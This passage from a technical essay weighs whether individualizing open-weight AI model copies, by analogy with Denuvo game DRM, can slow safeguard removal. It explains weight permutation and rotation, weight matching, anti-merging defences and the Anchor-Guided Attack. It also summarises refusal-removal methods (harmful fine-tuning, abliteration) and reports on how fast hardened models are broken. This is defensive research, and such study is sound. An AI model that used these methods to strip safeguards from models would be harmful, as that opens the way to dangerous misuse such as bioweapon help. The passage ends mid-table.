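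Bypasses also have drawbacks, mainly security risks. Users have to turn off important Windows protections and install a stranger's hypervisor, which then has complete control of the computer. Early bypasses also ran less reliably on Intel processors than on AMD ones. FitGirl, who repackages pirated games for easier downloading, at first refused to distribute bypasses but reversed that decision after the developers removed some of the riskiest requirements. Van der Sar writes in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that traditional cracks remained popular because they do not require users to disable security features.

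Irdeto told TorrentFreak that it was preparing updated protection for the affected games, and that the update would not need to run at the same deep level as the hypervisors. *У Irdeto опять проблемы*, an article on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru, reports that a cracker named ARTIFACT had to rework the bypass after Irdeto strengthened Denuvo in recent games. ARTIFACT was absent for several weeks and then published a bypass for a new *Final Fantasy* game. If the report is right, the update seems to have delayed that cracker by weeks.

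Vendors could also make games contact a server more often. HotHardware mentions an unconfirmed report that some titles might require an online check every 14 days. Such checks would inconvenience paying customers and could make games unplayable if the servers closed. Developers of open-weight models do not have this option because the models run offline.

### Legal action against crackers

Denuvo sued voices38 in a US federal court in September 2026 without knowing who the cracker was. The complaint lists a Discord user ID, a Reddit account and seven profiles on Steam, the main online shop for PC games. Van der Sar points out that crackers have to buy a game before they can crack it, and that purchases on Steam leave payment details. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions* reports that Denuvo later asked the court for permission to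 demand account details, internet addresses and Steam transaction histories, and disclosed that it had found cryptocurrency transactions by the cracker.

These leads come from online accounts and payments, so Denuvo did not need a mark in the cracked games to find them. They exist because the cracker had to buy from a shop that keeps records, whereas someone who can download a model anonymously leaves no purchase record.

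*Denuvo gegen Voices38* (Frank, 2026) reports that the court allowed nine data requests instead of the 46 Denuvo originally wanted, and that the cracker went on to publish more games. The lawsuit may have deterred other people. DenuvOwO, which had published bypasses for more than 60 games, stopped work in September, and a large piracy forum removed its links. Tom's Hardware quotes a source close to the matter who thought the lawsuit was probably the reason. According to the same article, others will probably replicate the group's work fairly easily, since it relied on common open-source tools.

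### What the delay was worth

Irdeto's strongest claim for Denuvo is that it protects games in the weeks after launch, when they earn the most. Irdeto says that protection at launch correlates with up to 20% higher total revenue. It gives two different averages for the time before a crack on the same page, 180 days and more than 365 days, without explaining how it calculated either.

William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, provides independent evidence. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* summarizes his study of 86 games that used Denuvo on Steam between 2014 and 2022. Publishers rarely disclose sales, so Volckmann estimated them from user reviews and player counts. A crack in the first week reduced revenue by about 20%, and one after six weeks reduced it by about 5%. TechSpot reports that the loss was close to zero if the protection lasted 12 weeks.

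News reports differ on the average loss. heise online's *Games* gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first 12 weeks, while Slashdot gives an average of 19%. These estimates are all well below the losses Irdeto has suggested elsewhere. A datasheet from Irdeto (2022) compares a game that had Denuvo with its prequel, which did not, and reports that the prequel sold 40% less in its first week and 30% less over 15 weeks. The prequel had better reviews, but two games are too few to show that the protection caused the difference.

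Volckmann's results support the idea that delay is valuable, but they do not show how much of the delay came from individualization. The protected games also had obfuscated code, along with hardware-bound tokens and code that differed between games. Volckmann compared cracked games with uncracked ones, so the results measure the cost of a crack, not the contribution of each defence. The data also end before the bypasses of 2026.

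After the first 12 weeks, a game brings in so little revenue that a crack hardly matters. Tom's Hardware notes that some publishers have later removed Denuvo, which pleases players and may save fees. By contrast, if an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, removing its safeguards may be as dangerous in its second year as in its first week. Delaying that removal by a few months is therefore worth less to the model's developer than delaying a crack is to a games publisher.

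### Which breaks remained contained

Whether a break spread depended largely on what the attackers shared:

| What attackers share | Whether it works for others | What the vendor can do |
|---|---|---|
| A Denuvo token | Only on matching hardware, or hardware that appears to match | Refuse to issue new tokens |
| A manufacturer's DVD key | Yes | Revoke it, at the expense of all that manufacturer's customers |
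| A cracked game | Yes, but only that version of the game | Change the protection in the next version |
| Tools for one version of Denuvo | Probably on several games, with some work | Release a new version of Denuvo |
| A hypervisor bypass | On many games, with some adaptation | Detect or obstruct the hypervisor |
| An unprotected program or decrypted film | Yes | Nothing technical |

These cases mostly support the rule that individualization limits the damage when attackers share a secret that belongs to one device and the vendor can reject it, but does little once attackers have automated the break or shared the finished product. DVD keys add the condition that the vendor must be able to revoke a key without cutting off too many honest customers.

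Denuvo's record between 2020 and 2025 does not fit the rule well. Pirates could share a finished crack with everyone, yet most games remained uncracked for years, mainly because the first break was difficult and few people attempted it. The protection also differed between games, so crackers had to repeat some of the work for every title. Making each customer's copy different would have added little, since one cracked copy of each game was enough for all pirates. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent to varying the protection between games would be to change how they build safeguards from one model to the next, which they could do while still giving every recipient the same file.

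*Mass Effect: Andromeda* is another exception. Its developer contained the crack without revoking anything, by releasing a new version that pirates wanted and could not yet play. This works only if the new version offers something the old one lacks. People who already have a tampered model good enough for their purposes have no reason to wait for the next one.

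## Reordering and rotating weights, and how weight matching undoes it

The easiest way to individualize a model is to change its weights without changing what it computes. Such function-preserving changes resemble moving a licence check to another address in a program. They require no training, only reordering weights and multiplying some matrices. As with software, the developer can recreate a variant later from one stored random number per recipient. All variants give identical outputs apart from tiny rounding differences, so the developer would hardly need to test them separately.

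### Three changes that preserve the outputs

Most language models are Transformers, networks that represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called a vector. Two kinds of layers take turns updating these vectors. Attention layers pass information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes which changes to the weights this design allows.

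The first is to reorder neurons. A feed-forward layer takes a token's vector x and calculates

φ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and φ is a simple function that the layer applies to each number separately. Each number that goes through φ belongs to one hidden neuron. The developer can put the neurons in any order, provided that their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The new weights are W₁P, b₁P and PᵀW₂, where Pᵀ restores the original order. In a small language model that Theus and colleagues trained, each layer had 2,048 hidden neurons, which allows about 10^5,894 different orders.

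The second change is to the attention layers, each of which has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three matrices, Q, K and V, to get a query, a key and a value. The query of token x and the key of token y give a score, xQKᵀyᵀ, which determines how much of y's value goes to x. The developer can pick any invertible matrix A, meaning one that another matrix, A⁻¹, exactly reverses. Replacing Q with QA and K with K(A⁻¹)ᵀ turns the score into xQAA⁻¹Kᵀyᵀ, which equals the original score. In the simplest case, the developer doubles all the queries and halves all the keys. Similarly, the developer can use a second invertible matrix, B, to replace V with VB and the head's output matrix O with B⁻¹O. Every head in every layer can have its own A and B.

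The third change is to rotate the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds its result to. The developer chooses a rotation R, multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream by R on the right, and multiplies every matrix that reads from it by Rᵀ on the left. Transformers rescale the vector between layers according to its length, which a rotation doesn't change. Some models also subtract the average or apply learned scales at this point, and the developer has to move these steps into the neighbouring weights before rotating. The stream runs through the whole model, so all layers have to share the same R.

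In many current language models, the developer has less choice for queries and keys because the models use rotary position encoding. This method records where a token is in the text by rotating its query and key, two coordinates at a time, through angles that depend on its position. The score becomes xQSKᵀyᵀ, where S is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. Inserting A gives xQASA⁻¹Kᵀyᵀ, which equals the original score only if ASA⁻¹ = S at every distance. If each pair of coordinates rotates at its own speed, A can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. For a head with 128 coordinates, the developer can then choose only 128 numbers instead of 16,384. The restriction doesn't apply to values and outputs, because rotary encoding doesn't rotate them.

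### Why a patch fails on a rearranged copy

Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) + 1·ReLU(2x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. At x = 1, the first neuron contributes 3 and the second contributes 2, so the output is 5. A copy with the two neurons swapped also gives 5. Suppose someone uses the original to make a patch that subtracts 1 from the second output weight.

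| Copy | Patch | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 3·1 + 1·2 = 5 |
| Swapped | None | 1·2 + 3·1 = 5 |
| Original | Subtract 1 from the second output weight | 3·1 + 0·2 = 3 |
| Swapped | Subtract 1 from the second output weight | 1·2 + 2·1 = 4 |
| Swapped | Subtract 1 from the first output weight | 0·2 + 3·1 = 3 |

The unmodified patch produces the wrong result on the swapped copy because it weakens the wrong neuron. Swapping the patch's entries in the same way makes it work again.

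The same is true of large models. A patch D changes W₁ to W₁ + D. The holder of a copy with W₁P needs the patch DP instead. Function-preserving changes therefore block direct reuse of weight patches, but every patch has a converted version that works exactly as intended. The defence depends on whether users can find P, A, B and R, or at least the relation between their own copy and the patch author's.

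### How weight matching works

Weight matching recovers that relation from the weights alone. For reordered neurons, a program calculates how similar each neuron in one copy is to each neuron in the other, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. This is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm, published in 1955, solves without trying every pairing. A layer with 2,048 neurons has 10^5,894 possible orders, but matching it takes only about 4.2 million similarity scores. Anckaert and colleagues' warning that the number of versions does not measure strength applies here too.

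For the matrices in attention, the program can use least squares to find the matrix T by which to multiply one copy's weights so that they come as close as possible to the other copy's. If T has to be a rotation, as in the residual stream, this is called a Procrustes problem. Both problems can be solved without trial and error or training data.

Researchers developed these methods to combine models, not to attack them. Two networks trained separately on the same task may learn similar neurons but store them in different positions, so averaging their weights produces a poor model. In 2020, Singh and Jaggi lined up neurons before averaging them. In 2022, *Git Re-Basin*, by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, proposed a method that uses linear assignment and needs no data. Finding the exact best order for all layers at once is too hard for large networks, so the method improves the order of one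 layer at a time while keeping the others fixed. Theus and colleagues report that *Git Re-Basin* could blend certain image networks without any loss, but that reordering alone often failed for Transformers.

Theus and colleagues extended matching to rotations of the residual stream and to attention heads. They tested it on pairs of models trained from different random starting points and measured the loss barrier, which is how much worse a blend of the two models performs than the two do on average. For small image Transformers on a standard image dataset, the barrier was 1.69 with plain averaging and 0.36 after weight matching. It fell to zero when they started from the matched weights and adjusted the alignment through training. For two small language models, the three figures were 4.35, 1.57 and 0.41. The training mainly refined the rotation and barely changed the order of the neurons.

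These experiments are harder than matching two variants of one model, because separately trained networks have no exact correspondence and the program can only look for the best approximation. Variants that differ only by function-preserving changes do have an exact correspondence, which the developer created.

### Models built to resist merging

The main tests of function-preserving changes as a defence come from attempts to make models "unmergeable", which aim to stop free-riders from blending a company's fine-tuned model into their own. A common merging method, task arithmetic, subtracts the original model's weights from those of each fine-tuned version, then scales the differences and adds them to the original. Each difference is a weight patch, so a change that ruins task arithmetic should also ruin the reuse of patches.

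Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, introduced a defence called PaRaMS. It uses linear assignment in reverse, to find the neuron order that puts the weights as far as possible from those of the public original. It also multiplies the coordinates of queries, keys and values by random factors and compensates elsewhere. In one test, Wei and colleagues merged a protected model that recognizes cars with an unprotected one that classifies satellite and aerial images. The merged model's accuracy fell from 70% to 0.5% on cars and from 94% to 2% on satellite and aerial images. A merged version of the language model Llama 2 recognized emotions in text with 21.4% accuracy instead of 97.6%.

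They then tested PaRaMS against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker can search for the order and scaling factors that bring the protected weights closest to the public original. Merging gave 84.13% accuracy without protection and 7.12% with it, and the attack raised the latter to 80.32%. As a countermeasure, they set a random 10% of the protected model's weights to zero. This limited accuracy after the attack to 64.35%, but it also lowered the protected model's own accuracy from 97.46% to 96.33%, so the protection no longer preserved the model's function exactly.

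In *Model Unmerging*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) considered PaRaMS too easy to reverse and proposed MergeLock, which concentrates on attention. MergeLock inserts the matrices A and B described above, each combining a random matrix, a reordering and a rescaling. The developer can also give these matrices to a user as a key for restoring a mergeable model. In one set of tests, merging a protected model with seven others in turn reduced the average accuracy from 78.1% to 3.8%.

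Wang and colleagues also tried to align the protected models before merging. This restored the average to only 5.4% for MergeLock, compared with 77.8% for PaRaMS, and they concluded that recovery would require data or a lot of computing power. However, their attack on MergeLock searched only for rotations, and MergeLock also stretches and compresses the weights, which no rotation can reverse. The test therefore left open whether a less restricted kind of matching would succeed.

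The closest measurement of a mismatched patch is in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which aims to protect adapters. Jang and colleagues changed some adapters in the way MergeLock does and applied them to an unchanged image model, ViT-B/32. Average accuracy over eight tasks was between 4% and 6%, compared with 88% with the normal adapters and 42% with no adapter. Adapters changed with two versions of PaRaMS still reached 84% and 88%. PaRaMS can only rescale adapters, not reorder neurons, so this suggests that mild rescaling may not stop a patch from working.

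These experiments measured how well models performed tasks such as classifying images, and none tested safeguards. The patches added skills instead of removing refusals. Both kinds of patch are applied with the same arithmetic, but the damage from a mismatch could differ.

### The Anchor-Guided Attack

In June 2026, Guo, Zheng and colleagues showed in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* that less restricted matching defeats MergeLock. Their Anchor-Guided Attack relies on how little fine-tuning changes a model. They found that the difference between a fine-tuned model and its public original was typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the original weights.

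Let W be one weight matrix in the public model, τ the change from fine-tuning, and A the developer's secret matrix. The protected weights are (W + τ)A, or WA + τA, which is almost the same as WA because τ is small. The attacker can therefore calculate the T that brings (W + τ)AT closest to W, and this T approximately reverses A. The attack uses least squares for attention and linear assignment for the order of the neurons.

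The attacker doesn't need to know whether the developer used a defence, or which one. Guo and colleagues applied the attack to every model before merging, including unprotected ones. The table shows the merged models' average performance on the protected model's task. The figures are accuracies for ViT-B/32 and the small language model GPT-2, and average benchmark scores for Qwen2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights.

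| Model | Defence | Merged without attack | Merged after attack | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | PaRaMS | 5.49 | 66.39 | 67.23 |
| ViT-B/32 | PaRaMS with some weights set to zero | 5.50 | 64.98 | 67.23 |
| ViT-B/32 | MergeLock | 5.10 | 66.39 | 67.23 |
| ViT-B/32 | MergeBarrier | 29.32 | 60.80 | 67.23 |
| GPT-2 | MergeLock | 54.80 | 67.38 | 68.79 |
| GPT-2 | MergeBarrier | 50.69 | 59.86 | 68.79 |
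| Qwen2-7B | MergeLock | 2.26 | 49.01 | 49.10 |
| Qwen2-7B | MergeBarrier | 15.80 | 47.09 | 49.10 |

The attack was least effective against MergeBarrier, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging*. MergeBarrier rotates the attention weights, but it also replaces the function φ in the feed-forward layers with an approximation, which no rearrangement of the weights can reverse. Guo and colleagues therefore replaced the altered feed-forward layers with those of the public model, which lost whatever fine-tuning had changed there. The attack still recovered most of the lost performance on ViT-B/32 and Qwen2-7B, and about half of it on GPT-2.

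Combining defences hardly helped. With PaRaMS and MergeLock together, the attack still raised accuracy on ViT-B/32 to 66.39%. Adding MergeBarrier reduced this to 60.66%, about the same as with MergeBarrier alone.

Guo and colleagues also prove when recovery is exact. For reordered neurons, the condition is

‖τ‖ < δ/2

where ‖τ‖ is the size of the fine-tuning change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and δ is the smallest distance between the public weights and any reordering of them. The reordering with the smallest distance swaps the two most similar neurons. If the weights of these two are a distance d apart, δ is √2·d, so recovery is certain as long as fine-tuning has changed the layer by less than about 0.71·d.

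Guo and colleagues believe that fine-tuning almost always meets this condition. Their main evidence is that τ is small compared with the public weights as a whole. This doesn't prove that the condition holds, because a layer could contain two nearly identical neurons, but a program that mixed them up would probably do little damage.

For attention, they prove only that the error is at most ‖τ‖. This guarantee is weak, because an attacker who discarded the protected attention weights and used the public ones would also stay within this bound, while losing everything that fine-tuning had changed there. The measured accuracies are better evidence that the attack works. The proof does help explain why the results for PaRaMS and MergeLock are the same, since the secret matrix cancels out of the formula for the recovered weights.

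### A defence that moves the model away from its anchor

Guo and colleagues propose a counter-defence, Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a penalty that pushes the attention weights away from the public ones until the distance reaches 5% of the public weights' size. The developer then inserts secret matrices as before. Because τ is larger, an attacker can estimate these matrices less accurately from the public model.

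On ViT-B/32, the Anchor-Guided Attack raised the accuracy of merged models to only 27.42% against this defence, compared with 66.39% against MergeLock and 50.56% against MergeGuard. MergeGuard, introduced in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025), spreads a task's information over more weights and then perturbs some of them. The average accuracy of the protected models themselves fell only slightly, from 88.81% to 88.11%.

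These tests used the attack that the defence was designed to stop, so they provide little evidence of how well it works against an attacker who adapts to it. Wei and colleagues had already identified an attack that doesn't depend on the distance between weights, in which the attacker trains a fresh copy of the public model to imitate the protected model's answers. In their test, this gave 82.27% accuracy after merging. They considered the attack impractical for free-riders because it takes more resources than fine-tuning a new model.

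The counter-defence is also limited for individualization, because it increases the distance between a fine-tuned model and its public original but not between two recipients' variants of that fine-tuned model.

### Two recipients and no public original

The Anchor-Guided Attack needs the public original as its anchor, so a developer could try to block it by never releasing a plain copy and sending each recipient a variant with its own secret changes. What follows is an inference from the formulas above, not a published experiment.

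Suppose Anna and Ben receive variants of the same model. For one attention head, Anna has the query weights QA₁ and Ben has QA₂. Neither knows Q, A₁ or A₂, but multiplying Anna's weights by T = A₁⁻¹A₂ gives exactly Ben's, so Anna's copy can serve as the anchor for Ben's. The two copies have no fine-tuning difference, so τ is zero, and least squares finds T with no error apart from rounding.

They would have more than enough information to do this. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers and heads of 128 coordinates, the query weights of one head give 524,288 equations for the 16,384 unknown entries of T. If the model uses rotary position encoding, T has only 128 unknowns.

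Rotating the residual stream would not prevent this. Every language model has a table with one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and users need to know which row belongs to which token to run the model. Anna and Ben can therefore compare the rows for the same tokens and solve a Procrustes problem to find the rotation between their copies. Once they undo the rotation, each of Anna's hidden neurons has an exact counterpart in Ben's copy. If the developer has also reordered the attention heads, Anna and Ben can pair the heads by comparing the products QKᵀ, which don't depend on A₁ or A₂. Theus and colleagues use the same products to match heads.

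Once Anna and Ben know how their copies are related, they can convert patches. If Anna makes a patch D for her query weights, Ben needs DT. For the key weights he needs D(T⁻¹)ᵀ, and for the feed-forward layers he needs the same patch with its entries reordered. The converted patch has the same effect on his model as the original has on hers.

Ben doesn't have to know Anna, because if any recipient posts a variant publicly, everyone else can use it as an anchor and convert patches made for it. If a developer releases individualized copies of a fine-tuned model but has already published the model it was fine-tuned from, that earlier model can serve as an approximate anchor.

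Recipients might not even need a second copy if they converted their own into an agreed standard form. They could sort the hidden neurons by the length of their incoming weight vectors, which rotating the stream doesn't change, and calculate standard queries and keys from QKᵀ. Patches for the standard form would then work on every variant. Jacob and colleagues expected overlapping layers of changes to hinder such conversion in software, but layering function-preserving changes to weights doesn't give the attacker more to find. Two successive reorderings are equivalent to one, and the product of two invertible matrices is a single invertible matrix.

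If this inference is right, adapting a known patch to another copy (*a* in the cost model) would take no more work than running a matching program, which someone would have to write only once. Function-preserving changes would make more work for users who apply a patch without checking whether it fits, but not for those with a suitable tool. Users could also fine-tune their own variant instead of using other people's patches.

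The developer could make matching less exact by adding a little random noise to each copy. The variants would no longer be strictly equivalent, and too much noise would make them worse at their tasks. A little may not help much, because the attacker has many more equations than unknowns and the errors tend to average out. The results for PaRaMS are consistent with this. Setting a tenth of the weights to zero limited Wei and colleagues' own attack to 64.35% accuracy, compared with 84.13% for merging without protection, but it reduced accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points against the Anchor-Guided Attack.

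## Tampering recipes that work on any copy

Someone must convert a weight patch before it works on a rearranged copy, but a tampering recipe needs no conversion because each user calculates the change from their own copy's weights and activations. If the developer has moved a neuron from position 12 to position 900, a user who runs the recipe still measures how that neuron's weights affect the result.

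Owners of different variants can therefore follow the same recipe and make different changes that have the same effect. Individualization hinders these owners only if it distorts these measurements or slows the process that relies on them.

### Fine-tuning and direction removal

Most recipes for removing refusals fall into two families. In the first, harmful fine-tuning, the user trains the model further on examples that answer requests it would normally refuse. At each step, a program calculates the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the example, and the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss depends on each weight. An optimizer then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss.

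The other family needs no training. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in chat models depended largely on a single direction in the residual stream. Changing the weights so that no layer can write along this direction mostly stops the model from refusing. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper that proposes a defence, describes how hobbyists turned this into a technique called abliteration.

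According to *Fool's Gold*, later studies found that refusals in newer models involve several directions, some specific to one category of request. Measuring with poorly chosen prompts can also yield a direction that has no effect. A direction-removal recipe from 2024 may therefore fail on a newer model, but hobbyists have since developed versions that remove several directions.

### Training on a reordered copy

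Reordering a copy's neurons has no effect on fine-tuning. To see why, write all the weights as one long list θ, and let L(θ) be the loss on the attacker's examples. Let P be a permutation that reorders hidden neurons. The reordered copy gives the same output for every input, so it has the same loss on any examples, including ones the developer has never seen:

L(Pθ) = L(θ)

Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives Pᵀ∇L(Pθ) = ∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient. Since Pᵀ reverses P, it follows that

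∇L(Pθ) = P∇L(θ)

In words, the gradient at the permuted weights is the permuted gradient. One step of gradient descent with step size η on the reordered copy therefore gives

Pθ − η∇L(Pθ) = P(θ − η∇L(θ))

The right-hand side is what the attacker would get by training the original for one step and then reordering the result. The same argument applies to every later step. If Anna has the original, Ben has the reordered copy, and both train on the same examples in the same order, their tampered models will differ only by P and give the same answers. Rounding causes small deviations, as it does between runs on different hardware.

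The two-neuron network from the patch example, 3·ReLU(x) + 1·ReLU(2x), illustrates this. Its output at x = 1 is 5. Suppose an attacker wants it to be 3 and trains the two output weights, using half the squared error as the loss. The error is 2, and the gradient for each output weight is the error times its neuron's output. In the rescaled copy in the table, the developer has halved the second neuron's incoming weight and doubled its output weight, which leaves the function unchanged.

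| Copy | Step size | Output weights before | Output weights after one step | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 3 and 1 | 2.8 and 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Swapped | 0.1 | 1 and 3 | 0.6 and 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Rescaled | 0.1 | 3 and 2 | 2.8 and 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Rescaled | 0.25 | 3 and 2 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 4.0 |

Swapping the neurons makes no difference. Rescaling slows the attacker down, but a larger step size makes up for it.

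Direction removal also works on altered copies. Rotating the residual stream by R turns every activation h into hR, so a user who measures the refusal direction on the rotated copy finds rR instead of r. Because rotations preserve lengths and angles, removing the part of hR that lies along rR gives the same vector as removing the part of h along r and then rotating. Reordering hidden neurons, or rescaling queries and keys, doesn't change the residual stream, so r stays the same.

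### How the choice of optimizer matters

The derivation for permutations extends to other function-preserving changes, with one complication. Let M be an invertible matrix that changes the weights from θ to Mθ without changing the loss. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that gradient descent on the changed copy is equivalent to updating the original weights to

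θ − η·M⁻¹(M⁻¹)ᵀ∇L(θ)

For permutations and rotations, M⁻¹ equals Mᵀ, so the two matrices in front of the gradient cancel and the update is unchanged. For rescaling, they don't cancel. If the developer multiplies a head's queries by c and divides its keys by c, the query weights are updated 1/c² times as fast as before and the key weights c² times as fast. With c = 2, the query weights are updated at a quarter of the original speed and the key weights at four times that speed.

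Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam, a very common optimizer, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Reordering the weights reorders these sizes with them, so the result is the same, but rotation mixes the weights, which changes the sizes. For example, if two weights have gradients of 3 and 4, Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. After a rotation that turns these gradients into 5 and 0, the first step moves only one weight. Training then takes a different path, which might be slower but still reduces the loss.

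Adam is less sensitive to rescaling than gradient descent, because dividing by the gradient's size cancels one of the two factors of c. Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, so rotating the matrix rotates the step in the same way. The natural gradient method measures a step by how much it changes the model's outputs. None of these changes to the weights affect the method, but its exact form takes far too much computation for large models.

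| Optimizer | Reordering | Rotation | Rescaling by c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Same result | Same result | Learning speeds change by a factor of c² |
| Adam | Same result | Different path | Learning speeds change by a factor of about c |
| Muon | Same result | Same result | Learning speeds change by a factor of about c |
| Natural gradient (exact) | Same result | Same result | Same result |

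The entries for Adam and Muon follow from their update rules, and no published experiment has tested them on individualized models. People often train a model's vocabulary table with Adam even when they train the rest with Muon, and rotating the stream would then still have some effect.

### Results across model families

The same recipe can work on models that differ far more than two variants of one model would. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) applied harmful fine-tuning and direction removal to five Llama-3 models from Meta (1 to 405 billion parameters) and five Qwen-2.5 models from Alibaba (0.5 to 72 billion). The original Llama-3 models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biological weapons. After tampering, they complied with up to 95%. Results for the Qwen-2.5 models were similar.

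Tampering hardly changed the Llama-3 models' knowledge of biology relevant to weapons, as measured by a multiple-choice test on which they scored between about 55% and 85%, depending on size. Fine-tuning made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, while direction removal left their quality almost unchanged.

Dombrowski and colleagues used a single machine with eight H100 graphics processors, which they say is enough for models of up to about 300 billion parameters. They had to write separate code to fine-tune a compressed version of the 405-billion-parameter model, and could not apply direction removal to it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues likewise say in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk there comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.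 This barrier is the same whether or not the copies differ.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had hardened against attacks. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 while reducing performance on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%.

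These scores come from the most effective attack on each model, and Hossain and colleagues let a program try 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. The results therefore show that a general procedure works on all 21 models if the attacker tunes it automatically, but not that the same fixed settings would work on all of them.

Newer results support this. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured how likely five models were to begin their answer with a refusal. Harmful fine-tuning lowered the probability from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. The paper's defence recovered 63% to 83% of the loss, but it operates during fine-tuning, and Hossain and colleagues point out that open-weight developers can't make users apply it.

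### From model families to variants of one model

Two variants of the same model have much more in common than Llama and Qwen models, which come from different companies and differ in training data, size and weights. A recipe that works on both families should therefore also work on lightly altered copies of one model. This is an inference, because the published tests do not include individualized variants with safeguards. For reordered and rotated copies, though, the derivation above makes it nearly certain.

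Nobody designed Llama to differ from Qwen in a way that disrupts a recipe, which weakens the inference. A developer could choose differences between variants for that purpose. Rescaling is an obvious candidate, since copies rescaled differently give identical answers but respond differently to the same training.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues ran a small test of this kind while studying a different question. They made six versions of Pythia-14M, a tiny language model, by rescaling its queries and keys by different factors. They trained all six to memorize the same 128 random associations, with the same settings and the same examples in the same order. Every version reached the target, the fastest in 865 steps and the slowest in 1,825. That difference would inconvenience an attacker but not prevent the attack. However, memorizing random associations is a different task from unlearning refusals,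 and each version was trained only once.

The hardened Llama models are a tougher test because they are versions of one model that their developers altered to resist attacks. One team even simulated direction removal during training. All five still exceeded 0.74 in the *TamperBench* tests, though after a search for suitable settings.

### Models hardened against tampering

The best argument that recipes don't work everywhere comes from models whose developers have tried to make tampering slow. Some defences simulate attacks during training to teach the model to withstand them. Others try to remove dangerous knowledge (unlearning) in a way that further training can't easily reverse.

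Developers often report that such defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. Casper and colleagues reviewed this work and concluded that the best defences withstood only several hundred steps when outside researchers attacked them. They also argued that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the attack take more work.

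One reason for the discrepancy is that a defence can look strong against an attacker who has chosen the wrong settings. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to restore biology knowledge that different defences had suppressed in versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The test had four choices per question, so guessing gives 25%. With the smallest step size, a version protected by TAR, a defence that simulates attacks, still scored only 31% after 510 steps. With the next larger size it reached 61% after about 126 steps, and with even larger sizes it took 66 steps. At one of these sizes, nine different defences all failed within 23 to 70 steps.

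Filtering the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text stripped of material related to biological threats. A program first searched for suspicious terms. In the strictest version, it discarded every document with at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a second program read the flagged documents from the final stage's training data and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the models performed about as well on unrelated tasks as one trained on unfiltered data.

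The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the other defences tested. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid one of the other defences. A short fine-tuning run can't uncover knowledge that a model never learned, so the attacker has to teach it the subject.

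Even so, each attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors, or about $136 at an illustrative $4 per processor-hour. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that the user puts in the prompt. Combining such information with fine-tuning defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tested, including filtering combined with other methods.

Filtering also protects against only some kinds of misuse. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that it can keep knowledge of whole technical fields out of a model, but does not produce durable habits such as refusing harmful requests. When OpenAI researchers tried filtering on gpt-oss, it was ineffective even for technical knowledge. It is unclear whether the method or its implementation caused the failure.

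In the cost model, filtering raises *r*, the cost of replaying a known attack on another copy, even if every recipient has the same file. Individualization aims to raise *a*, the cost of adapting the attack to a different copy, which filtering does not affect.

### Apparent resistance from rescaling

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues questioned how much of the filtered models' resistance comes from missing knowledge. They rescaled the queries and keys in every attention head of the unfiltered model and the most strictly filtered one from *Deep Ignorance*, without changing either model's answers. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,172 multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons and tested them on another 100. The table shows the median number of steps to first reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, and the average accuracies after 293 steps.

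| Model | Rescaling | Steps to 60% | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, new questions |
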